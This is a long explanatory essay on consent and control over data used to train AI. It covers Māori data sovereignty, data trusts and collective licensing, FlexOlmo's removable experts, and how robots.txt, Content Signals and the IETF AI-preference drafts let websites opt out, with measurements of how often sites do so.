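One argument for Whisper is that it is free to download, and a school can use it to subtitle a Māori video without asking anyone. Jones agrees that AI tools can help revive Indigenous languages. But he told Context that he was concerned to see a non-Māori organisation release a model of the Māori language, and that developers scrape the web with little regard for bias or intellectual property. In the RNZ release he said that Te Hiku's tools recognise Māori better than those of the big technology companies. If Whisper recognised Māori as well as Te Hiku's tools do, his case for Te Hiku's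 models would be weaker, but his objection to how OpenAI got the speech would not change.

Other developers can now build on Whisper. Hugging Face's *Whisper Small Maori* describes a small version of the model that a developer trained further on the Māori recordings in FLEURS, without needing anything from Te Hiku. The resulting model has a word error rate of 30.5% on FLEURS, which isn't directly comparable with Te Hiku's 10% because the two figures come from different tests.

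### The Waikato experiments

Researchers at the University of Waikato took on a broader and harder task than speech recognition. They tried to get language models to hold a conversation in Māori without sending data overseas. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* describes their tests of more than fifteen downloadable models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

The Waikato team could not afford to pretrain its own model. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 processors that cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, or at least $400 million for the chips alone. The Waikato team mostly used ordinary graphics cards on the university's Hamilton campus. These were powerful enough for fine-tuning, a short round of further training on an existing model.

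Suitable data was scarce too. The team gathered theses, government documents, old newspapers, parliamentary debates and a Māori Bible. The Māori portion of a widely used web corpus was of poor quality and often in other languages. The team also needed question-and-answer pairs to teach a model to answer questions. No good set existed in Māori, so they ran about 30% of an English set through Google Translate, which produced poor Māori.

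The results were mostly bad. A fine-tuned Llama 2 repeated the word *momo* until it ran out of space. It also attributed the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs signed with the British Crown in 1840, to the governments of India and Asia. InternLM2, a Chinese model, translated questions into English without answering them. The team then stopped fine-tuning and gave unmodified models a Māori document to consult while answering. Most still gave useless replies, but NeMo, a 12-billion-weight model from Mistral and NVIDIA, gave reasonable ones.

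The project did better on narrower tasks. A small model distinguished genuine Māori from machine translation with about 98% accuracy, and another restored missing macrons, the marks over long vowels, reasonably well. Although the project was about Māori data sovereignty, some of its best results came from Whisper, which OpenAI had built without Māori consent. Whisper transcribed Māori so well that the team saw no need to train it further.

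None of these models is newer than mid-2024, so the test is weak evidence of what a current one could do on the same hardware. But newer models will not fix the shortage of text that prevents pretraining a Māori model from scratch. Even Olmo 3, a fairly small model, was trained on trillions of tokens, and more money would not help because that much Māori text has never been written. A community that wants a conversational model will probably have to adapt one that somebody else pretrained, and accept however that developer handled consent.

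Running such a model locally still lets the community process private recordings without sending them to a company, and the company cannot later withdraw the copy or raise its price. The community would have less say over what the model has already learned about Māori history.

### What a licence can enforce, and against whom

Te Hiku is in its strongest position with users of its interface, who Kukutai notes must sign a legally binding agreement before they get access. Te Hiku could sue a user who broke the agreement, or cut them off, which is faster and cheaper. Catching the breach is harder, because a transcript from Te Hiku's service looks like any other once it is in a training set.

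The licence may not bind someone who copies a recording from the web without signing anything. Copyright might help if Te Hiku holds the rights, but only where the copying requires permission. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the most widely used open licences, says its licences do not govern uses that fall under an exception to copyright. The same limit applies to any community licence that relies on copyright. If a court decides that training is fair use, the developer can ignore the licence's terms on surveillance or benefit to Māori.

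The licence gives Te Hiku no claim against a company that gathered its Māori speech elsewhere. New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a *taonga*, a treasure, but Kukutai writes that the country has no Māori data sovereignty law. She concludes that the best defence may be Māori communities themselves.

The New Zealand government has only issued advice. data.govt.nz's *Māori Data and AI* advises businesses to avoid training AI on Māori data without explicit permission and to involve Māori early in decisions. The guidance is deliberately general, and the government plans to replace it with something more detailed. A New Zealand firm could follow the guidance when building its own model and still buy a model from a foreign company that trained on Māori data without asking permission.

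Other Indigenous technologists have faced similar problems. Natives in Tech's *Indigenous Open Source Software License* is a draft for people who want to protect work done for their communities while engaging with outsiders. It covers software, while Te Hiku's licence also covers recordings and the models trained on them.

The Māori company Āhau relies on encryption. Families use its app to store genealogies, which many Māori consider sacred, on their own devices or on a computer run by their kin group. Āhau keeps no copy on its own servers. Encryption works even against a company that ignores licences, and it is probably a better choice than a licence for genealogies. It would suit Te Hiku less well, because the station wants its tribes' scattered members to hear the language.

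### What a community gains by owning the model

If Te Hiku had licensed its recordings to a large company, it could have asked for money, credit and limits on use, but the company would still have decided which dialect the model favoured and when the model was good enough to release. Because Te Hiku trains the model itself, its language specialists could hold back the version that misspelled Far North speech. Te Hiku can also offer other organisations a working tool in exchange for recordings, which helped it reach an agreement with RNZ.

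Owning the model also lets Te Hiku help other communities. Papa Reo, its main research project, aims to give smaller Indigenous groups a platform to build their own speech tools, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Te Hiku has begun extending its tools to Hawaiian. NVIDIA reports that Native Hawaiians and the Mohawk people of south-eastern Canada have started similar projects.

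Few communities could copy Te Hiku quickly. It started with decades of broadcasts and the trust of the people recorded in them, and many smaller languages have neither a radio archive nor 2,500 volunteers. Te Hiku also depends on public money. New Zealand's government is funding Papa Reo for seven years from 2020, and when that grant ends, Te Hiku will have to find other money for staff and processors without selling the recordings.

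## Data trusts and collective bargaining over data

Te Hiku Media can bargain because few others have recordings like its own. Most people whose text ends up in a pretraining corpus have nothing comparable to offer. If the small Welsh-language newspaper blocks every crawler, a developer loses only a tiny fraction of a corpus of trillions of tokens. The newspaper might bargain better by pooling its rights with those of many other sources, so that a single body can grant or refuse permission for all of them.

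### Who holds the rights, and what they owe the members

*Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposed that people place their rights over personal data, such as medical records and social media posts, in a data trust. A trustee would exercise many people's rights together and negotiate on their behalf. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company for a copy of their data, move some of it to another service and, in certain circumstances, have it erased. Few people use these rights, and one person's request rarely changes a company's behaviour.

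The trustee owes the members undivided loyalty. She may draw a fee, but she may not let her own interests conflict with theirs. If a member sues, the trustee has to show that she acted properly, and a court can enforce the trust's terms. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore reject proposals to make companies the trustees of the data they collect. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not be a trustee for the authors whose books it trains on.

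Delacroix and Lawrence wanted many trusts with different terms. One might open its members' data to medical researchers, while another might seek the highest price, and members could switch between them. But the GDPR lets people appoint a nonprofit only to pursue complaints and claims for them, so lawmakers would have to change it before a trustee could demand access or erasure. A trust that held copyrights would avoid this problem because trusts already commonly hold intellectual property, so a group of novelists could probably set one up now.

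Several other bodies pool data or rights. *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people*, from the Open Data Institute, warns that people use the same label for different arrangements. The table therefore shows only what is typical.

| Form | Who holds the rights | Who decides | Duty to members | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | The trustee | The trustee, within the trust's terms | Undivided loyalty, which a court can enforce | Follows the exit procedure in the trust's terms |
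| Data cooperative | The members, who license the cooperative | The members, usually with one vote each | Directors serve the cooperative as a whole | Resigns under its rules |
| Data union | The members | The members or negotiators they elect | Whatever its rules promise | Withdraws its mandate to negotiate |
| Collecting society | The society, by transfer or licence | Its board and general meeting | In the EU, a legal duty to act in rightholders' best interests | Gives notice, of up to six months in the EU |

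These differences matter most to someone who wants to keep their data out of AI training. The terms of a trust can forbid training outright, which leaves the trustee no power to sell permission. A collecting society, by contrast, exists mainly to sell licences. The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) offers blanket licences, which cover a whole catalogue for one fee. It shares the income among all the relevant rightholders because it cannot trace every copied extract.

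### Collective bodies in 2026

No data trust appears to have supplied text for pretraining or kept text out of a corpus. Collecting societies have come closer. Wiggin's *AI and Publishing* describes a UK scheme that the Copyright Licensing Agency is developing with one society for publishers and another for authors. Publishers opt in and choose which works to offer and for which uses, including training. The societies began by recruiting publishers and left licensing deals with AI companies for later.

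Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* reports that Sweden's music society STIM and the US Copyright Clearance Center also offer collective AI licences, but it quotes a 2025 survey of EU governments that found such licensing for training "remains rare in the EU". The German music society GEMA sued OpenAI instead, and a Munich court found that a model's memorisation of protected text could infringe copyright.

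The Internet Licensing Collective, until recently called the RSL Collective, signed its first licensee in November 2026. In *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*, Guaglione (2026) reports that Yahoo will pay a blanket fee linked to revenue, and that publishers of any size can take part. The fee covers the use of publishers' pages to answer users' questions in Scout, Yahoo's AI search engine, but not pretraining.

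Large publishers have also organised. The Guardian, the BBC and three other British news organisations launched the SPUR coalition in February 2026, and more than 40 members, including the New York Times, had joined by October. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) describes SPUR's aim as common standards for licensing deals. The New York Times already has its own deal with Amazon, so SPUR is more like a trade association than a union that could call a strike.

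### What EU law requires of a data intermediary

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates companies that connect people or organisations holding data with those who want to use it. Such an intermediary must notify a national authority before it starts work, run the service through a separate legal entity, and avoid using the data for its own purposes. When it helps individuals exercise their data rights, it must act in their best interests, which is fairly close to a trustee's duty. The Act also lets organisations register to collect data that people donate for the public good.

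The Act does not apply to services that focus on copyright-protected content. It could cover a cooperative of patients who share their health records, but not a society that licenses newspaper archives. The Act therefore provides a model of a neutral intermediary for most text in a pretraining corpus, but it does not regulate the bodies most likely to bargain over that text.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen these rules and move them into the Data Act. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, explains that registration would become voluntary and that only registered providers could use an official EU label. SealMetrics' *Data Intermediation Services*, a software vendor's guide, says that only 27 providers had registered, though 100 to 150 were expected. It also says that the proposal would drop the requirement for a separate legal entity.

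Some of these changes may not last. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), revised wording from EU governments in April 2026 explicitly required intermediaries to give data holders and data users fair and non-discriminatory access, including on price. The current Act has a similar duty. This duty protects small developers, but it could also make it harder for an intermediary to turn away a company its members distrust. In June, two European Parliament committees produced a joint draft with further rules on intermediaries, summarised in MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). EU leaders have asked for agreement by the end of 2026, and the existing rules apply until a new law replaces them.

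*The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that voluntary registration could make the trust label meaningless. Few intermediaries have registered, which gives the Commission some reason for a lighter regime. But members who cannot easily inspect an intermediary's dealings need enforceable rules more than they need a label.

### Ten newspapers and an eleventh

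Suppose ten regional newspapers carry nearly the same news. If one withdraws from a corpus, the developer loses nothing, because the other nine cover the same events. If all ten withdraw, the model becomes worse at regional news, which costs the developer 10 units of money. The most any group can demand is the value the corpus would lose without its text, so a single newspaper can demand nothing, while all ten together can demand up to 10 units.

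They would probably settle for less than 10, since they also lose income if the talks fail. But suppose they got the full amount and took 1 unit each. The developer could then approach one newspaper privately and offer it 2. The newspaper would double its income, the developer would save 8, and the other nine would have nothing the developer still needed. Each of the ten knows that the others may get the same offer, so each has a reason to accept first.

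The coalition can prevent this if its members give it exclusive rights, because a newspaper that has handed over its rights cannot sell them again. Exclusive rights conflict with the easy switching that Delacroix and Lawrence wanted. The developer can lure members away one by one if they are free to leave at any moment, but members who can never leave have little protection against a bad trustee. Requiring a few months' notice is a reasonable compromise.

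Suppose an eleventh newspaper covers the same events but never joins the coalition. If the ten withdraw, the developer uses the eleventh and loses nothing, so the coalition's maximum falls from 10 to 0. If the ten refuse to sell, the eleventh's text is the only source left, and it can ask for up to 10. If the coalition is still willing to sell, the two sides will undercut each other until the price falls towards zero. If the eleventh gives its text away, neither side can charge anything.

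The loss is smaller when the outsider is a weaker substitute. If the eleventh newspaper's text would save the developer 6 of the 10 units, the coalition can still demand up to 4. A small group with text that the developer values and nobody else has can therefore have more bargaining power than a large group whose text has many substitutes.

Real collecting societies already face this problem. Wolters Kluwer notes that they have little bargaining power against AI companies that can negotiate directly with large content suppliers. The consultancy Mather Economics forecasts that collective licensing could bring in 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, Guaglione reports. The example suggests that publishers could get close to that much only if few good substitutes stayed outside the collective.

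A newspaper can keep its own articles out of the training data without waiting for other newspapers to do the same, but the model will still learn about the same events from their coverage.

### Data strikes and old copies

Researchers use the term data leverage for the power people have over a technology company because it depends on their data. *Data Leverage* (2020) describes several ways to use this power, including the data strike, in which people withhold or delete data to weaken a company's systems. The paper suggests that a strike can spread without much central leadership, as hashtag campaigns do, and that organisers might recruit heavy users first because their data has more influence.

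The ten newspapers show why loose coordination may achieve little in pretraining. If a thousand bloggers stopped posting recipes, it would not have much effect on a model trained on millions of others. A strike by most of the people who answer questions about a rare programming language would do more harm, because the model's developer could not easily replace their answers.

*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) cites the Hollywood strikes as an example of people organising successfully over the use of their work and likenesses as data. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a developer facing a data strike usually already has years of the strikers' text. When screenwriters and actors withheld their labour in 2023, the studios could not get the next year's scripts from an archive.

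*Data Leverage* argues that a strike's effect depends on how well regulation can force companies to retrain or delete models that learned from withdrawn data. Without such rules, strikers can still deny a developer new text, which matters most for news, prices and software documentation. This may help explain why Yahoo's deal is for search, which needs current information. Strikers could also demand that developers apply new opt-outs to old crawls, as the Apertus team did voluntarily.

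### FlexOlmo and consent that owners can withdraw

A change in how developers build models could make it much easier to withdraw text after training. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a model with separate parts for separate data owners. It is a mixture of experts, a common design in which each layer has several parallel modules, called experts, and a small component called a router decides which of them process each token. Developers normally train all the experts together on all the data. FlexOlmo's training works differently:

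1. The developer trains an ordinary model on public text. The FlexOlmo team's version had 7 billion weights and saw 1 trillion tokens.
2. Each data owner takes a copy, adds a second expert beside the public one and trains only that expert on its own data, for 50 billion tokens. Everything from the public model stays frozen, so all the owners' experts learn to work with the same partner.
3. The owner returns the expert with a list of numbers that represents the kind of text it learned from. The text itself never leaves the owner's computers.
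4. The developer combines the experts. For each token, the router compares these lists with what the model is processing and activates the four experts that match best.

If an owner withdraws consent, the developer deletes its expert and the matching list of numbers. The remaining model needs no further training.

The team tested the design with a public expert and seven others trained on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. These collections mostly stood in for private data, and no outside data owners took part. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the combined model, a gain of about 24%, although the paper's abstract gives 41%. The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 and the code score from 1.1 to 17.2.

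Keeping the data separate did not lower performance much. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A conventional mixture of experts trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same amount of compute, and 51.5 when it used about twice as much compute and was trained on all the data.

Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but barely affected its performance on unrelated tasks. The team had filtered news out of the public model's training text, yet that model still scored 76.0 at writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full model. On these numbers, news publishers would have little to bargain with. But the task tested how well the model wrote news, as judged by another language model, and a test of recent facts might have shown a larger loss.

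An owner also needs to know whether the developer could recover its text from the expert. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and generated ten continuations. The model produced a close match for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on the collection. They recommend that owners of sensitive data train with differential privacy, which mathematically limits what a model can reveal about any one record.

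Revocation works best when one company runs the model on its own servers and a contract obliges it to delete the expert. The Allen Institute for AI has released FlexOlmo for anyone to download, so deleting an expert from its own copy would not affect other copies. Deleting an expert also does not remove what the public model learned from its own training text. If a developer later post-trained all the parts together, the shared weights could absorb some of what the experts had learned, making removal less complete.

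A small newspaper would have trouble using this system alone. The public model took three days on 512 processors, which suggests that an owner with eight such processors would need about two weeks to train an expert. The newspaper also has far fewer than 50 billion tokens, which is a more serious obstacle. It would have to share an expert with other publications, perhaps through a trust. If it left, the trust would have to retrain the expert without its data, though this would take far less computing than retraining a whole model.

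### Can collective bargaining work fairly?

Ten newspapers that agree on a price for their data look much like a cartel. Priest (2021), in *The Future of Music Copyright Collectives in the Digital Streaming Age*, explains that governments regulate music licensing so heavily because a body controlling most popular songs could charge monopoly prices. Earl (2020), in *Regulating the Blanket License*, recounts that ASCAP and BMI, the two largest American societies for songwriters, have operated under antitrust settlements since 1941.

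Defenders can reply that blanket licences also spare buyers thousands of separate negotiations, and that a court can keep prices reasonable. This seems to me a good case for collective payment, but the settlements require ASCAP and BMI to license anyone who applies and allow songwriters to make their own deals. Under similar terms for text, a coalition could not refuse developers, who could weaken it by making separate deals with its members. Societies must also be careful about which uses they license. *Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) examines whether Nordic societies comply with EU law when their licences extend to uses that copyright exceptions already allow without permission.

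Low participation is another weakness. Delacroix and Lawrence expected little public interest in data trusts and feared the trusts would mainly help people who already understood the risks. They considered enrolling everyone in a publicly funded default trust, with reminders and an easy way to leave, as some countries do with workplace pensions. Wolters Kluwer finds the same problem in voluntary licensing, where small creators often lack the time or knowledge to join.

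A levy could pay rightholders without requiring them to join a bargaining group. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that companies selling access to AI models in the EU pay a share of that revenue into a common fund. Collecting societies would distribute most of it, and some would go to libraries, archives and other stewards of public content. A newspaper outside a bargaining group could no longer undermine the group's deal, because developers would owe the levy whichever newspapers they used. In exchange, rightholders would lose their opt-out for publicly available text and could refuse its use only by putting it behind a paywall or another access control. This would benefit authors who want payment but hurt communities that want their published stories kept out of training data.

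Members also need a way to hold their representatives to account. A trustee's strict duties help little if she cannot pay for the harm she causes, and Delacroix and Lawrence leave open whether trustees should carry insurance or answer to a regulator. Even if a representative body is honest, its payments may not reach creators. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports a warning that licensing fees go to rightholders, who are often publishers or record labels rather than the people who made the work. Open Future would reserve a guaranteed share of its fund for authors and performers, but has not settled the size of that share.

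## How a website tells AI crawlers not to use its text

A newspaper that would rather refuse AI developers its text than negotiate with them can do so on its own, by publishing a few lines for crawlers to read before they copy its pages. Several competing formats for these lines now exist. All of them work only if developers cooperate, and most websites use none of them.

### Rules that name a crawler

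The oldest format, robots.txt, dates from 1994. The file sits at the root of a website, and its rules come in groups. Each group starts with the name of a crawler, or with an asterisk for all crawlers that the file doesn't name, and then lists what that crawler may and may not fetch. Suppose the Welsh newspaper published this file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

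User-agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /subscribers/
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press-releases/ train-ai=y
```

The first two groups are requests that GPTBot and CCBot (Common Crawl's crawler) not crawl any of the site. The last group allows every other crawler to fetch everything except the subscribers' pages. Its final three lines use newer formats and concern what a company does with a page after fetching it.

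A crawler follows the group that names it and ignores the asterisk group. If the newspaper later added a group that allowed a library's crawler but didn't repeat the lines about training, those lines would no longer apply to that crawler.

Naming crawlers in robots.txt works best when a company uses different names for different purposes. OpenAI collects training text with GPTBot and pages for ChatGPT's search with OAI-SearchBot, according to AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide for website owners. A site can refuse one and admit the other. But the owner has to know every crawler's name, and a new crawler can fetch everything until the owner adds a line for it.

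### Rules that name a use

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) lets a website reserve the right to mine its content. TDM stands for text and data mining, the EU's legal term for automated analysis. The site can state the reservation in a small file on its server, in a page's code or in the header that the server sends with each page, and it can attach a policy with more detailed terms. A community group at W3C, the web standards body, finished the protocol in 2024, but it is not on W3C's standards track. Few sites have adopted it. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) searched the webs of five European countries and found TDMRep files with an opt-out on 1 to 173 domains per country.

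Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other companies' websites, introduced Content Signals in 2025. The format adds one line to robots.txt, with separate settings for search, AI answers and AI training. The newspaper's line allows search, disallows AI training and sets no preference for AI answers.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a common format through a group called AI Preferences (AIPREF). The group has one draft on vocabulary and another on how to attach a preference to a page.

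*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines two uses of a text, training and search. Training means using a text to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content, so training a spam filter does not count. Search means using a text in an application that mainly directs people to the original page. The results must link to that page and may show excerpts that help people judge its relevance, but summaries do not count as search. A site that allows search also allows the search company to train models on its pages, as long as those models are used only for search.

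For each use, a developer records the site's preference as allowed, disallowed or unknown. If the newspaper wrote "Train-AI=n", software that follows the draft would discard the line because of the capital letters and record "unknown". When two statements conflict, the stricter one applies, although a contract between the parties may override both.

*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) specifies the Content-Usage line in the newspaper's file. A site can also send the same statement in the header of an individual page. Within robots.txt, the rule with the longest matching path applies, so the newspaper's Content-Usage rules refuse training everywhere except on its press releases. But its Content Signals line mistakenly refuses training on the whole site, and a developer that reads both formats would probably treat the press releases as refused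 too.

### Where the IETF drafts stand

The IETF group planned to finish in August 2025, according to the IETF's *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025). That September it issued a last call, the final request for objections before a draft moves on, but did not reach consensus. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports several participants' objection that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Search engines use AI throughout their systems, so a publisher that refused "AI use" might drop out of the search results it depends on.

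The group then tried to define preferences by purpose, with categories for training, search and AI output. The proposal on output did not withstand scrutiny, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated account of a March meeting.

Training was also hard to define. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a dispute over whether the category should cover only models designed to generate content. Critics of this limit feared that a company could train a model for some other purpose and later use it to generate text. In a poll, participants preferred a definition that covered AI models in general. Keller and Thomson's August draft falls somewhere in between, because its definition depends on how developers use a model rather than what they designed it for. According to a note at the top, none of the draft reflects consensus. AI観測ラボ reports that by October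 the group was distinguishing three uses, the third being AI answers.

IETF drafts expire after six months, and in July 2026 the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page listed the October 2025 version of the draft on attaching preferences as expired. Illyes and Thomson published a new version on 19 August, which keeps the draft active until 20 February 2027. The group had planned to send both documents for approval that August, but they were still unfinished in October.

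### One token for four companies

Meanwhile, in late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a simpler, shared opt-out from training, as Cooper (2026) describes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. The idea comes from *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a proposal by Kelley, an Anthropic employee, that the IETF group has not adopted. A site writes an ordinary robots.txt group but replaces the crawler's name with a token for a purpose, such as AI training. That one group then applies to all the participating companies, presumably including any crawlers they launch later.

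OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the scheme as voluntary and promises support "in the coming months". OpenAI will also keep its existing crawler controls. *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) reports that the companies are not all handling the token in the same way. Google will apply it to grounding as well as training. In grounding, the Gemini model consults web pages while answering. A publisher that wants Gemini to cite its pages but not train on them may therefore be unable to express that with the token.

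Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that on 1 March 2027 Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs. A site that relies on these tags will lose its opt-out if its owner never hears about the change.

### The open web and the publishers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, objects to the IETF's work on these signals. In a June statement, EFF (2026) says that journalists use crawlers to investigate discrimination, archives use them to preserve websites and shoppers use them to compare prices. AIPREF's signals could become legally binding in some countries, which would let website operators forbid these uses. EFF is more worried about Web Bot Auth, another IETF group, which is developing ways for crawlers to prove their identity cryptographically. Sites could then admit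 only approved crawlers and charge for approval, which would exclude researchers, archivists and startups that cannot pay. EFF accepts that AI crawlers strain some websites and that AI answers may reduce visits to publishers' sites, but it does not think these problems should be solved by building restrictions into the web's neutral standards.

This objection is more convincing against Web Bot Auth than against AIPREF. A Content-Usage line leaves the page open to every crawler, and a reporter who searches pages for evidence of discrimination is not training a generative model. But cautious institutions may follow a stated preference even where the law lets them ignore it. An earlier version of the vocabulary, Keller and Thomson (2025), gave examples of good reasons to ignore a preference, such as making captions for deaf people, improving access to web archives or detecting harmful uploads.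 The August 2026 version drops these examples, although in April one participant argued for keeping such a list to reassure libraries and universities.

At the April meeting, publishers' advocates complained instead that crawling by AI systems that look up pages to answer questions is replacing ordinary search traffic, and that small publishers are losing readers as a result. They also objected to answers that damage a publisher's reputation, such as wrong travel itineraries and "Frankenstein recipes" that mix several cooks' instructions. Another participant replied that controlling how people use information after publication goes against the basic bargain of the open web. Most of the publishers' evidence is about AI answers, which refusing training does not prevent. The category that the IETF group has had most trouble defining therefore matters more to these publishers than the one for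 training.

Some publishers may not feel free to refuse AI training. Participants at the March meeting worried that search engines could require publishers to consent to it in order to appear in search results. Few small newspapers could reject that condition.

### What a signal misses

Like robots.txt, the newer signals do not cover copies on other sites. A pirate site could publish a novel with the line "train-ai=y" even if the novelist has posted a refusal on her own website. The IETF warned in 2025 that a preference reflects only the wishes of the person who posted the content, who may have no right to control its use. The rule that the stricter statement wins would help her only if the developer noticed that both pages contained the same book.

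Every copy of a file would include a preference embedded in it. This can work for photographs, but Illyes and Thomson note that plain text has no standard place for such a label. They also mention registries, which are databases that would link a work to its owner's preference wherever the work appeared. The AIPREF group's charter rules out creating one.

Under Illyes and Thomson's draft, a new refusal also does not apply to copies a crawler has already made. The crawler follows the robots.txt file that was current when it fetched the page, so the refusal takes effect only after the crawler has collected the updated file and fetched the page again. The Apertus team went further than the draft would require by applying opt-outs retroactively.

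Rules that name crawlers leave further gaps, because site owners rarely name them all. Among the sites in Lawenda's study that opt out this way, 20% to 42% name only one company's crawlers, depending on the country, and 18% to 53% block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. If a site doesn't block CCBot, a developer it has blocked could still get its text from Common Crawl, unless the developer applies opt-outs to other people's crawls, as OpenAI does.

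### Do crawlers obey?

Common Crawl appears to respect websites' refusals to be crawled. Lawenda drew a random sample of Slovak domains and compared those that Common Crawl had recorded with those it had not. Of the recorded sites, 0.35% block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, compared with 2.75% of the others, as one would expect if the crawler respects refusals.

Other crawlers have a worse record. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, who found that crawlers complied less as the rules became stricter. Many seldom checked robots.txt, and malicious ones disguised themselves as crawlers with fewer restrictions. The study covers crawlers in general, so it doesn't establish how often the largest AI developers break the rules. Hutiri and colleagues also cite Lee and colleagues, who found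 hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a dataset for models that handle images and text. This is strong evidence that the dataset's builders did not act on written notices, but weaker evidence about robots.txt, since a page can carry a copyright notice even if the site's robots.txt allows every crawler.

A website's server log records each visit, so the owner can catch a crawler that ignores a Disallow rule. The newer signals, including the four companies' token, are harder to check because the log doesn't show what a company did with a page it had permission to fetch. The IETF's charter for the AIPREF group excludes enforcement and auditing from its scope. An owner who distrusts a developer would do better to block its crawler outright, though this may also remove the site from the company's other services.

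### Who sets the opt-outs

In October 2026, Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl to measure how many websites opt out and who makes the decision. Of these, 3,445,751 sites responded. He counted a site as opting out if, for example, it barred a known AI crawler from all its pages, refused training through Content Signals or used TDMRep. He then compared the sites' robots.txt files with the standard files of website platforms and hosting companies to see whether the owner or a vendor had written them.

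Between 0.70% of sites (Germany) and 3.82% (the Czech Republic) opt out. Vendors' default settings account for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. How many of a vendor's sites opt out depends mostly on whether the setting starts on or off:

| Vendor | Opt-out setting | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish online shop platform | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
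| Shoptet, an online shop platform | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3% (Czech), 62.4% (Slovak), 67.0% (Hungarian) |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the owner turns it on | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Off until the owner turns it on | 0.19% |

Shoptet's setting is new. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 of its shops and found that the opt-out line had appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026. Without that template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. A comparison made in July would have shown a much smaller difference between the Czech Republic and Germany, so the October figures are not a sign of Czech hostility to AI.

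Opt-outs in Poland, Hungary and Germany come most often from files that Lawenda could not trace to a vendor or match to another site's file. Site owners did not write all of these files themselves, since 43% looked software-generated.

Lists taken from Common Crawl also miss many of the sites that block it. To measure the effect, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the full Slovak register. Of the sites that responded, 4.30% opt out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Vendor defaults account for 30% of the opt-outs in the random sample and 71% of those on the list. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason, but the Czech register does not publish a list that would allow the same check.

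Even if few sites opt out, they can account for a larger share of the text. Sites on a widely used popularity ranking are 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as other sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the ranking's top 10,000, 31.3% opt out. Lawenda also cites a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, which found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to three training corpora, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of domains.

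### Is a platform's default a refusal?

Shoptet refuses AI training by default on behalf of the shops that use it, so a Czech shopkeeper may have published a refusal without ever opening her settings. An AI developer might argue that it can ignore this refusal because she didn't choose it. She also may not hold the copyright in her product descriptions if a manufacturer wrote them. Lawenda calls such a signal "delegated consent" because an intermediary has set it for its users, and notes that its legal status is unsettled.

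But the same argument applies when a site's robots.txt contains no opt-out. Most website owners do not write their own robots.txt, so when the platform sets no opt-out, the owner usually hasn't made a decision either. Developers who disregard Shoptet's line because the site owner made no informed choice cannot consistently treat a missing line as permission.

The harm a default can do depends on what it blocks. Shoptet's default allows search, sets no rule for AI answers and refuses only training, so a shop loses little. IdoSell's setting keeps AI crawlers out more generally, which could hide a shop from customers who ask an assistant where to buy something. Defaults like these also reduce the amount of Czech, Slovak or Polish text available for training, even when owners would have been happy to supply it.

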